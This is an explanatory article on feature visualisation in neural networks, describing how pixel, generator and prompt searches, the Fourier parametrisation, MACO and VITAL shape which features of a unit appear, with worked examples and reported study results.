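# Feature visualisation in neural networks, and how the choice of search decides which features appear

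## How an exciting input is found, and where bias can enter

Feature visualisation is a group of methods for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and searches for an input, usually an image, that maximises that part's output. The resulting image is evidence of what the part does. Researchers use these images to work out how a classifier reaches its answers and to notice when it relies on something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. But the image depends on the search as well as the network, so two searches on the same part can return quite different images.

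### Units and their activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it. A unit is any part of the network that gives a single number for a given input x. That number is the unit's activation, written s(x).

The smallest unit of a neural network is a neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. For the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its output is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Feature visualisation keeps the trained weights fixed and changes only the input.

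Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which produces a grid of activations. Researchers call this grid a channel and often treat its average as one activation. A classifier's score for "volcano" is also a unit, as is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mix of many neurons' activations.

Much of the early work used InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Nine of its layers together contain more than 5,000 channels, according to the online textbook chapter *Learned Features*.

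Many current studies take their units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of parts, only a few of them active at once. Each part corresponds to a direction in activation space. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were not apparent from the individual neurons. Researchers disagree about whether the second network is necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few current tools work on neurons and respond to three of the usual reasons for avoiding them. Cammarata, in *Neural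 Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its evidence against neurons. The search works the same way with either kind of unit, because it requires only an s(x) that a computer can calculate.

### What photographs leave unseparated

The obvious way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most, called the top dataset examples. These are real pictures, and finding them takes only one pass through the collection. But things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. In an example from *Learned Features*, the images that excite a channel show a dog and a tennis ball. The channel may respond to the dog, to the ball, or only to the two together, and if every top photograph contains both, the photographs can't show which.

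Smaller difficulties include deciding how many photographs to keep and how to work out what they have in common. Researchers usually keep the top nine, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that those nine may show only one of several kinds of image that excite the unit.

A search that builds its own image can include the ball and leave out the dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as a main reason to prefer optimisation, since it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. In an example from their survey, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any bird. So they took a real photograph of a bird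 on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with an image editor. The network still reported a bird. The edited photograph is stronger evidence than the generated images because it doesn't depend on the search, but without the search they would have had little reason to make it.

### The 2009 method

The idea of treating this as an optimisation problem goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues' *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They studied small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 by 12). Their procedure, called gradient ascent, starts from random pixels. The computer works out whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the activation, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats until the activation stops rising by much. After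 every step they rescaled the pixel values to a fixed overall magnitude, because otherwise the search could raise many activations just by increasing the contrast.

The input that most excites a first-layer unit can be calculated without a search. The unit's activation before any cut-off is a weighted sum of the pixels, so among inputs of a fixed norm, the one proportional to the weights maximises it. Deeper units have no such shortcut, so Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) credits this work and applies the approach to image classifiers.

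### One formula for several searches

Most later methods fit a single statement. Choose z to maximise

s(G(z)) − λR(G(z))

Here z is whatever the computer can vary, G is the procedure that turns z into an input for the network, R is a regulariser (a penalty on inputs the researcher considers undesirable), and λ sets the penalty's weight.

In pixel search, z is the image itself and G leaves it unchanged. R might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, so that the search avoids speckle. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies the formula but confines the search to one part of the image's frequency description.

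Generator search uses a trained image generator as G. The generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture that resembles its training images, and the search varies the code. Nguyen and colleagues apply the penalty to the code instead of the image, a small departure from the formula.

Prompt search needs two more models. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. A text-conditioned diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with each step steered by a numerical encoding of a text, often from CLIP's text network. In *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024), z is that text input and G is the whole diffusion model. The method has no separate R because it relies on the diffusion model to keep the pictures realistic. One text can produce many pictures,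 depending on the noise, so the method maximises the average activation over noise.

| Search | What varies (z) | How it becomes an image (G) | Penalty (R) | Typical objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | the image | no change | hand-written, on the image | the unit's activation |
| Generator | a latent code | a trained image generator | mild, on the code | activation or log-probability of a class |
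| Prompt | words or their encoding | a text-conditioned diffusion model | often none | average activation, or log-probability of a class |

Even the search through photographs fits. There z is the number of a photograph in the collection, and G fetches it.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, v for how strongly a V-shaped contour shows and f for how much fur shows, and its length √(v² + f²) can be at most 1. The unit's activation is s = 3v + f, so the contour counts three times as much as the fur.

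A free search can reach every point in this disc. It ends at the point proportional to (3, 1), by the rule for weighted sums. That point is (0.949, 0.316), where s = 3.16. The picture is a sharp V with a trace of fur, which is a reasonably accurate representation of what the unit responds to.

Suppose the search is limited to two prompts, "fur", which produces the image (0, 1), and "dog face", which produces (0.6, 0.8). Their activations are 1 and 2.6, so the search returns "dog face". Although its activation is 82% of the maximum, the picture contains more fur than contour and suggests the wrong name for the unit, which responds mainly to a V. The search correctly chose the better prompt, but neither prompt produces the contour without the fur. This is the same problem as with the dog and the tennis ball.

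Nobody knows the true maximum of a real unit, so nobody can compute a figure like the 82%. A simple check is to feed in the bare contour (1, 0), which scores 3, more than the dog face. But someone must first suspect that the unit responds to the contour, and must have a way of drawing it.

### Four places where bias enters

Bias can enter through the objective, the set of images the search can reach, the weighting of images within that set, and the starting point together with the path the optimiser takes from it.

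**The objective.** For a class output, the researcher can maximise the raw score or the probability. The probabilities of all classes add up to one, so the search can raise one of them by suppressing the others, without adding much of the class itself. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures from raw scores, though they allow that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image which maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably excite the unit for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is particular to either. They favour the logarithm of the probability. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses that for class outputs and the plain activation for units inside the network. Maximising the raw score shows what raises that score, while maximising the probability shows what raises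 it above the others, so a difference between two pictures may come from the objective alone. Reversing the sign of the objective also changes the picture. In *Learned Features*, one InceptionV1 neuron reaches its highest activation on wheels, and minimising its activation gives something that seems to have eyes.

The problem with the two prompts came from the reachable set. Critics tend to find this fault in the G of other people's methods. Pennisi and colleagues object that an image generator can show only what its training data allows, which hinders the discovery of new biases, and they offer text as the wider space. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that a search over prompts considers only the image distributions that some prompt can produce. They argue that many sparse-autoencoder features are too fine-grained,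 or too hard to put into words, for any of these distributions to fit. Carnemolla and colleagues restrict the search further by allowing only whole vocabulary entries, which gives them a prompt that people can read, whereas DiffExplainer's basic version can settle on encodings that match no word.

When an unrestricted search runs over real pixels, the highest activations often come from patterns of fine noise that look like nothing. The two-number example doesn't show this problem because every point in the disc is a recognisable picture. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum from unrestricted search to dataset examples. Weak restriction avoids misleading correlations but produces images unlike those the network is used on. Strong restriction keeps the images realistic but lets the correlations back in. The right amount of restriction depends on whether the researcher wants to know what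 can excite the unit or what does excite it in ordinary pictures.

A search may be able to reach an image but be very unlikely to return it. Zhou and colleagues formalise this for pixel search. The x that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the factor exp(−λR(x)) is an unstated assumption about which images are likely. In the two-number example, let R = v, a penalty on sharp contours, and λ = 2.5. Under this assumption, a full contour is about twelve times less likely than none. The search maximises 0.5v + f and stops at (0.447, 0.894), a picture of fur with s = 2.24, although it could have reached any point in the disc. Real penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels have a similar effect, since they discourage genuine edges along with the noise, as Olah and colleagues note.

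Generators also have a weighting, which is learned from data and much harder to write down. Nguyen and colleagues concede that, when the model of natural images is powerful, this makes it unclear whether something in the picture comes from that model, the network under study, or both.

**The start and the path.** The example so far has only one peak, so every start leads to it. A different invented unit, s = max(3v, 2.9f), responds to contour or to fur. A search that starts from a furry image climbs to (0, 1), scores 2.9 out of a possible 3, and never shows the contour. Some researchers choose the start on purpose. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies features inside diffusion models, begins from an image already steered towards the feature, and some of what the final picture shows may come from that starting image.

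The optimiser's choice of coordinates has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues describe the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels. This leaves the peaks where they are but changes how quickly the search moves in each direction, and so which peak it climbs. They could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also acted as a hidden regulariser.

Searches from different random starts can all lead to the same peak in a unit's activation and miss a second kind of image that also excites it. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2009, when Erhan and colleagues thought their nine matching results might mean that each unit had a single peak. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge on similar pictures, but they also describe a face unit that responds to both human and lion faces.

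## Optimising pixels directly, from InceptionV1 to current vision models

Pixel search can in principle reach any image, but it needs a lot of help to produce one that people can interpret. Most current versions are based on the 2017 method in *Feature Visualization*, which Olah and colleagues developed on InceptionV1. Later researchers changed it mainly because it worked badly on larger networks.

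### Why plain gradient ascent returns noise

The method is gradient ascent from random noise, as Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. On its own, this produces the fine speckle mentioned earlier, and choosing the step size more carefully doesn't help. A long enough run usually brings out some of what the unit detects, but the speckle still dominates.

Part of the cause is the way convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through them. Some layers calculate an output only at every second position, and pooling layers reduce each small block of values to one. Some pixels therefore feed into more outputs than their neighbours do, and the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the activation, carries a checkerboard pattern. Gradient ascent adds the gradient to the image thousands of times, so the checkerboard builds up. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the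 explanation but say that they don't fully understand the patterns. They also think the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, images with small, calculated changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

### Penalties and random movements

One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect, because it penalises high frequencies more than low ones. Both methods also suppress real edges, which makes it harder to visualise units that respond to fine hair or wire mesh. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges, reduces this problem slightly.

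Another remedy is to move the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still produce the desired activation after being moved can grow. Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

Shifting the image works so well against speckle because it moves fine patterns through much more of their cycle than broad ones. On an image 224 pixels wide, a shift of 16 pixels moves a wave with one cycle across the image by 7% of a cycle, and a wave with 32 cycles by 2.3 cycles. A fine pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up with the network's grid is therefore misaligned at most steps, and its contributions cancel, while a broad shape hardly changes. By the same argument, fine texture that excites the unit wherever it lies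 should survive, whereas a penalty on high frequencies would suppress it.

Moving the image at random changes the objective. The search then maximises the average activation over many moved copies, and the image with the highest average may not be the one that activates the unit most without movement. The difference is largest for a unit that responds to a line at one exact position.

### What the Fourier parametrisation does

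The third part of the recipe changes the numbers that the computer varies. Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with a frequency f, the number of cycles across the image. A coefficient a_f records how strong the wave is and where its crests lie. The search varies a different number, c_f, and calculates the coefficient from it:

a_f = c_f / f

Slow waves are much stronger than fast ones in photographs, and dividing by f puts the two on a roughly equal footing. Lucent, a version of the original software for the PyTorch programming library, divides by the first power of f unless the user chooses otherwise. (The average brightness has f = 0 and needs separate treatment.)

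Now let g_f be the gradient of the activation with respect to a_f. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to c_f is g_f / f. A step of plain gradient ascent with step size η changes c_f by ηg_f / f, and converting back to a_f divides by f once more:

Δa_f = ηg_f / f²

Plain ascent on pixels would give Δa_f = ηg_f at every frequency, so equal gradients would move all waves equally far. In the Fourier version, a wave of 32 cycles moves only 1/1024 as far as a wave of one cycle with the same gradient. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps. With plain ascent in the Fourier version and a steady gradient, that many steps would move the 32-cycle wave as far as the one-cycle wave moves in two and a half steps.

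Olah and colleagues' own runs were less extreme because they used Adam, an optimiser that divides each number's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam largely cancels the 1/f in the gradient of c_f but leaves the 1/f from the conversion back, so the ratio for 32 cycles is nearer to 1/32. This ratio follows from the algebra, and they don't report measuring it.

The division by f is essential because a Fourier transform on its own only rotates the coordinate system, so plain ascent on the coefficients a_f takes the same steps as plain ascent on the pixels, up to a constant. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit the frequency representation with suppressing noise, but the update rule they print does not divide by f. If their code follows that rule, the smoothness of their images comes from the random shifts, rotations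 and rescaling that they also apply.

The recipe treats colour similarly. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training images and had the search vary three uncorrelated mixtures of the colours instead. Even this hand-written method therefore uses a little information about real photographs.

### The same peaks, but a different one reached

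Changing from a_f to c_f doesn't alter any image's activation, so the peaks stay where they are, but the search can reach a different one.

Suppose an image contains only two waves, a coarse one of a single cycle with strength a and a fine one of 32 cycles with strength b, and the computer rescales the image after every step so that a² + b² = 1. Let the unit's activation be s = a⁴ + 1.2b⁴. If neither strength is negative, the activation has two peaks, s = 1 for the coarse wave alone and s = 1.2 for the fine wave alone. Plain ascent on pixels climbs to the fine wave when the two strengths start equal, but the Fourier version changes b so slowly that it climbs to the coarse wave, the lower peak. Pixel ascent finds the fine wave whenever a starts below about 1.1 times b, while the Fourier version finds it only when a starts below 0.034 times b.

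A penalty changes the peaks themselves. Subtracting 0.5b² lowers the fine peak to 0.7, which makes the coarse wave the true maximum. Raising the weight from 0.5 to above 2.4 removes the fine peak altogether.

This distinction matters when checking a picture, because a longer search or a different starting point may still reveal a fine feature under the Fourier version, but no search can recover a peak that a penalty has removed. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart because searches stop after a fixed number of steps, often before the fine waves have grown. Olah and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the Fourier version only speeds up the search. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it does, but the Fourier version still seemed to reduce the speckle when all other restraints were switched off.

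Like the Fourier version, blurring the gradient instead of the image slows the growth of high-frequency patterns without preventing them. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* weakens this blur as the search proceeds, so that coarse structure forms first.

### Deeper networks and vision transformers

The recipe worked less well on later networks such as ResNets and vision transformers. ResNets are much deeper convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process each one using information from all the others.

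In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the 2017 method on a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the pictures. The pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers saw no such excess on the older networks LeNet and VGG. They suggest that the boost to low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep, and that fine patterns eventually get through no matter how many random transformations the search applies. This is a hypothesis, because they did not vary depth while holding everything else fixed.

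Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that the outcome depends on where the unit is in the transformer. Searches on the keys, queries and values, which are the numbers that control how patches exchange information, returned high-frequency patterns that looked alike in early and late layers. Searches on the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, returned readable pictures. In their main model, the feed-forward layers have 3,072 numbers per patch and the other layers have 768. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller layers encode several concepts in each number. This can't fully explain the high-frequency patterns, because Fel and colleagues measured excess high frequencies in pictures for class outputs, and training assigns each of those outputs a single class.

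Ghiasi and colleagues also showed that pixel search can work on transformers. They applied it to 38 models, with a total variation penalty, random shifts, added noise and random changes to the strength and offset of each colour. One of the resulting pictures looked like gravel. The photograph that most activated the same feature showed a lizard on a pebbly road, which left unclear whether the feature responded to the lizard or the pebbles. The generated picture pointed to the pebbles, and a map of the feature's activation in the photograph also highlighted the pebbles and not the lizard. The random colour changes make it harder to visualise a unit that responds to one particular shade of red, because that shade may not survive from step to step.

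They also found that vision transformers classify well after high frequencies are removed from their inputs, and depend on those frequencies much less than convolutional networks do. A transformer can therefore make little use of fine detail in photographs even though optimising pixels on the same kind of network produces a lot of it, so excess speckle in a visualisation is poor evidence about what the network uses.

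This makes it difficult to compare architectures. Zhu and Cangelosi ran one recipe with fixed settings on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and judged the pictures by eye. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse. The researchers attribute this to the way the transformer combines information from the whole image. Another possible explanation is that the recipe suits transformers less well, and a test of one recipe with fixed settings can't separate the two.

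Bladon and Bent (2026) succeeded on a 40-layer transformer by restricting the search further. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, they used V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain activity from V-JEPA 2's activations. They maximised the predicted activity of one brain region, after subtracting the average elsewhere in the cortex because many regions tend to rise together. They searched only greyscale images and allowed only the frequencies that fit on a 64 by 64 grid.

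For a region known to respond to faces, all five searches produced eyes, noses or jaws. None of the searches used an image generator, so the faces can't have come from a generator's training pictures. The best image reached a predicted activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for the one photograph of a face tested. In a separate colour experiment, starting at low resolution and adding detail later raised the face region's activity from 3.59 to 13.33 times the average of the other regions studied.

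Allowing colour barely changed the score (0.343) but covered the face with fine texture. The clearest face did not have the highest activation either, and Bladon and Bent recommend choosing pictures by inspection. This is risky when the researcher already knows that the region prefers faces. A grey search also can't show the patches of colour that V4, one of the regions they studied, is known to respond to.

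### MACO: natural frequencies, free positions

Fel and colleagues responded to the excess of high frequencies by taking the strength of each wave out of the search. Each coefficient has a magnitude r_f, which is the wave's strength, and a phase φ_f, which determines where its crests lie:

a_f = r_f e^(iφ_f)

MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation) sets every Fourier magnitude to its average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and varies only the phases. This halves the number of values to optimise and leaves no penalty weight to choose. The justification comes from experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. Each of the 256 steps also adds a little noise and crops the image at random, to about a quarter of its area on average. An optional mask fades out the parts of the image where the gradient stayed weak throughout the search.

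Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe on two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and on a ResNet. For each network and method, they made 500 pictures, each for one ImageNet class, and calculated three scores. Plausibility is the distance from a picture to real photographs of the class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares the pictures as a set with a set of photographs. Transferability is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class.

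MACO did better on all three measures, by very different margins. Its distance on the plausibility score was lower by 19% on FlexiViT, 40% on ViT and 32% on the ResNet. FID improved by only 8%, 6% and 2% respectively. Transferability improved most. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of MACO's ResNet pictures, compared with 20% to 64% of the older recipe's. On ViT, the range was 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the older recipe.

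These scores are higher for pictures that resemble photographs or that many classifiers agree on. Fel and colleagues excluded methods that use learned image models from the comparison because those models make pictures look more like natural images, which raises their scores. MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs, so the same objection applies to it, though less strongly. A picture that accurately showed a quirk of one network would also transfer badly to other classifiers.

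Their experiment on FlexiViT, which removed parts of the method, is more informative. Without noise, cropping or the mask, MACO reached an average class score of 11.7, while the Fourier search without its transformations reached 12.4. Fixing the magnitudes therefore lowered the activation by about 6%. It also made FID, where lower is better, slightly worse, at 324.5 for MACO against 312.5 for the Fourier search. Adding noise and cropping reduced MACO's FID to 208.1, while adding the 2017 transformations reduced the Fourier search's to 259.0. On this network, then, the gain in FID came from the noise and cropping, or from their combination with the fixed magnitudes.

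The complete version of MACO also reached a higher class score than the complete older recipe, 5.12 against 3.22. This is surprising because the Fourier search can choose any magnitudes, including MACO's, so it could have reached the same images. The difference must come from the random transformations, which change the objective, or from the path of the search.

To test whether the pictures help people, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 participants and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each trial showed two copies of one photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and the participant chose the copy that would excite the unit more. Participants saw pictures from the 2017 recipe, from MACO with the mask, from MACO without it, or no pictures. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes on three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

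Compared with no pictures, MACO's pictures roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice, and its pictures without the mask multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Both versions beat the 2017 recipe. The recipe's pictures did not differ significantly from no pictures, although the published figures imply a slight advantage that the study may have been too small to confirm.

The ViT was the hardest network to predict. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models, but allowing its benefit to vary between networks did not improve the fit of the statistical model. All the units were class outputs such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", so a participant who recognised the class could answer from general knowledge. In a pilot with easier positions for the squares, people who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time.

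MACO's constraint makes features with unusual spectra harder to visualise. Even stripes across a whole image have nearly all their energy in a few frequencies, but MACO spreads the energy over all frequencies in the proportions of an average photograph. For a unit that responds to wire mesh or to the dots of a printed page, the image may show a patch of that texture surrounded by other material, but the texture can't fill the image. MACO also fixes the total contrast, before any final adjustment of the pixel range. These limits follow from the method's definition, and none of these studies tested them on a unit known to prefer such a texture. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, which is often what a researcher hopes to find.

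A natural spectrum doesn't make an image natural, since natural magnitudes with random phases produce something like cloudy noise. MACO's search space also excludes nearly all real photographs, because almost none have exactly the average magnitudes.

Researchers still use both kinds of method. *SALVE* (2025) visualises sparse-autoencoder features using pixel search with total variation and random transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO to maximise the summed activation of the neurons behind a classifier's decision. Because the activations are summed, one neuron that activates strongly could dominate the picture.

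### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image that produces a distribution of activations inside the network similar to that of a set of reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 patches of training images that activate it most, with no two from the same image.

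The comparison works channel by channel in several layers. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 0, 0 and 1 at four positions in the generated picture, and the references have the sorted average values 3, 2, 1 and 0. The computer pairs the values by rank, 5 with 3, 1 with 2, and the two zeros with 1 and 0. The loss is the average squared difference, (4 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5, and the search changes the pixels to reduce it. A picture that repeats a dog's eye twenty times has too many high activations in some channel, so its loss is high. But the pairing ignores position, so a channel may have the right values in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues blame the matching for lost local detail and unrealistic structure, for example in a picture of a Persian cat.

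For inner neurons, the method multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes this estimate by distributing the target neuron's activation backwards through the network. The weighting reduces irrelevant content in the image. For example, patches that excite a neuron for animal ears may also contain grass, and matching all the activations without weighting would reproduce the grass.

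They tested the method on five networks trained on ImageNet. For each class picture, they checked whether the network under study recognised the intended class, and whether CLIP, which was not used in the search, did too. The Fourier search in this comparison used MACO's noise and cropping instead of the 2017 transformations.

| Network | Fourier, same network | MACO, same network | VITAL, same network | Fourier, CLIP | MACO, CLIP | VITAL, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
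|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The Fourier search and MACO differed only in whether the magnitudes were fixed, so the table also shows the effect of fixing them. Doing so helped CLIP recognise the class for all five networks, and helped the network itself recognise it for four.

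VITAL scores far higher than the other methods, but the test within the same network favours it, because that network will naturally label a picture "tiger" if its activations match those of tiger photographs. The CLIP scores are better evidence. They show that the pictures are recognisable, but not that they reveal what the unit responds to. On ViT-L-16, CLIP classified VITAL's pictures correctly more often than real photographs, which suggests that pictures score higher when they are typical of their class.

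Görgün and colleagues' experiments show how closely the pictures follow the references. When they contaminated the reference set with 5, 10 and then 20 images from other classes, CLIP's accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. ResNet50's own accuracy stayed above 99.8% throughout, so it would not have revealed the contamination. References chosen without regard to class or activation gave incoherent pictures.

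The class results in the table come from the version without relevance weighting. When the researchers applied the weighting to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture kept the cap and dropped the rest. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret a picture and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. By that account, the highly recognisable pictures partly show what photographs of the class contain.

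Inner neurons are a harder test. For 90 neurons of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from generated pictures with those from the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A picture from VITAL activated the neuron more strongly than a photograph 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the Fourier search and 26% for MACO. Fixing the magnitudes, as MACO does, therefore made the results slightly worse here.

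Two searches designed to maximise activation often produced lower activations than photographs did, which is odd because Bladon and Bent's search produced an activation four times as high as their photograph's. Cropping may be responsible, since the search raises the activation for crops that cover about a quarter of the picture, while the test uses the whole picture. Whatever the reason, these runs were poor at maximising activation, which makes them a weak baseline for VITAL.

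Scores can also differ from human impressions. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but ResNet50 recognised only 2.1% of the larger pictures, compared with 29.4% of the smaller ones.

In VITAL's main study with people, 58 volunteers rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of inner neurons matched the reference patches, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The rating against reference patches is nearly circular, since VITAL's search is designed to match those patches. The free descriptions are more convincing because nobody told the participants what to look for. A text model scored how close each description was to the true class, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that also uses stored activation statistics.

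A second study, with 42 people, repeated the task with the covered photographs on ResNet50. For four class outputs, participants chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier search. For nine inner neurons, which DeepInversion can't visualise, the figures were 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier search. Görgün and colleagues don't report a group that saw no pictures, so given the 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot, it is hard to know how much any of the pictures contributed.

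VITAL is less likely to show a feature that its reference images lack. If a class output also responds strongly to a watermark, but none of the 50 photographs has one, the loss doesn't push the search towards a watermark. Relevance weighting doesn't help, because it can only select among activations that the references produce. For an inner neuron, the references are the 50 strongest patches, which have the same limitations as other top dataset examples. Zhou and colleagues object more generally that hand-designed constraints, including those of the 2017 recipe, MACO and VITAL, may introduce biases from outside the network. With VITAL, a researcher can at least look through the 50 images and see what is missing.

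## One unit, several kinds of image: CLIP's neurons and guided facets

Many units respond to more than one kind of input, but the methods described so far usually give one picture of a unit, or several pictures of much the same thing. For example, a classifier's output for "grocery store" has to respond to both a shopfront across a car park and a close-up of a shelf of apples, although the two look nothing alike. Researchers call each kind of input a facet of the unit.

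### How a search loses facets

When a unit has several facets, a search tends either to draw some of them on top of each other, producing a nonsensical picture, or to draw one and omit the rest. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) links this difference to mutual inhibition, where evidence for one facet suppresses the response to another.

Suppose an image contains a human face of strength a and a lion's face of strength b, where a and b are non-negative and a² + b² = 1. If the image's score is s = a + b, the highest-scoring image is an equal mixture, which scores 1.41, compared with 1 for either face alone. If the two faces inhibit each other, so that s = a + b − 2ab, the equal mixture scores only 0.41, and the search ends at whichever face was stronger at the start.

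A facet can also activate a neuron too weakly for the search to find it. Goh and colleagues studied a neuron in CLIP's image network that responds to East Africa. They collected more than 400 images that activate it to different degrees and labelled them without seeing the activations. Flags and country names produced the strongest activations, but the medium ones, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. A search that maximises activation would probably produce a flag or a country name and miss what the neuron responds to most of the time. Top dataset examples have the same weakness, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also finds.

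### Starting from averages of real photographs

One remedy is to start the search near each facet in turn. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, did this for a variant of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For a class output, they recorded the 4,096 activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class produced in a late layer. They compressed these activations to 50 numbers per photograph, then to two using t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map. A clustering algorithm divided the map into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel, and started an ordinary pixel search from the resulting blurry image.

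For "grocery store", the ten searches produced rows of different fruit, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop. For "movie theater", they produced the seats inside and the façade by day and by night. Units inside the network have no class photographs, so Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable facets, and the variety increased from the third layer up.

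The starting blur contains the colours and rough layout of real photographs. To test how strongly the starting image controls the result, Nguyen and colleagues blended two photographs from different groups and started from the blend. The search usually settled on one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. Even when it started from a single photograph of an ostrich, it redrew the subject and produced more than one bird.

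Sometimes the search lost the facet it started from, which shows that the starting image alone doesn't determine the result. Photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers turned into whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the two facets share too many details, that the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so common that most starting images lead to them. For one unit inside the network, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

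When the facet does persist, the evidence is weaker. One search for "reel", the fishing tackle, started from a picture with a fish on grass and added more fish but no reels. The unit may respond to fish, which often appear in photographs of reels, or the search may just have added more of what was already in the picture.

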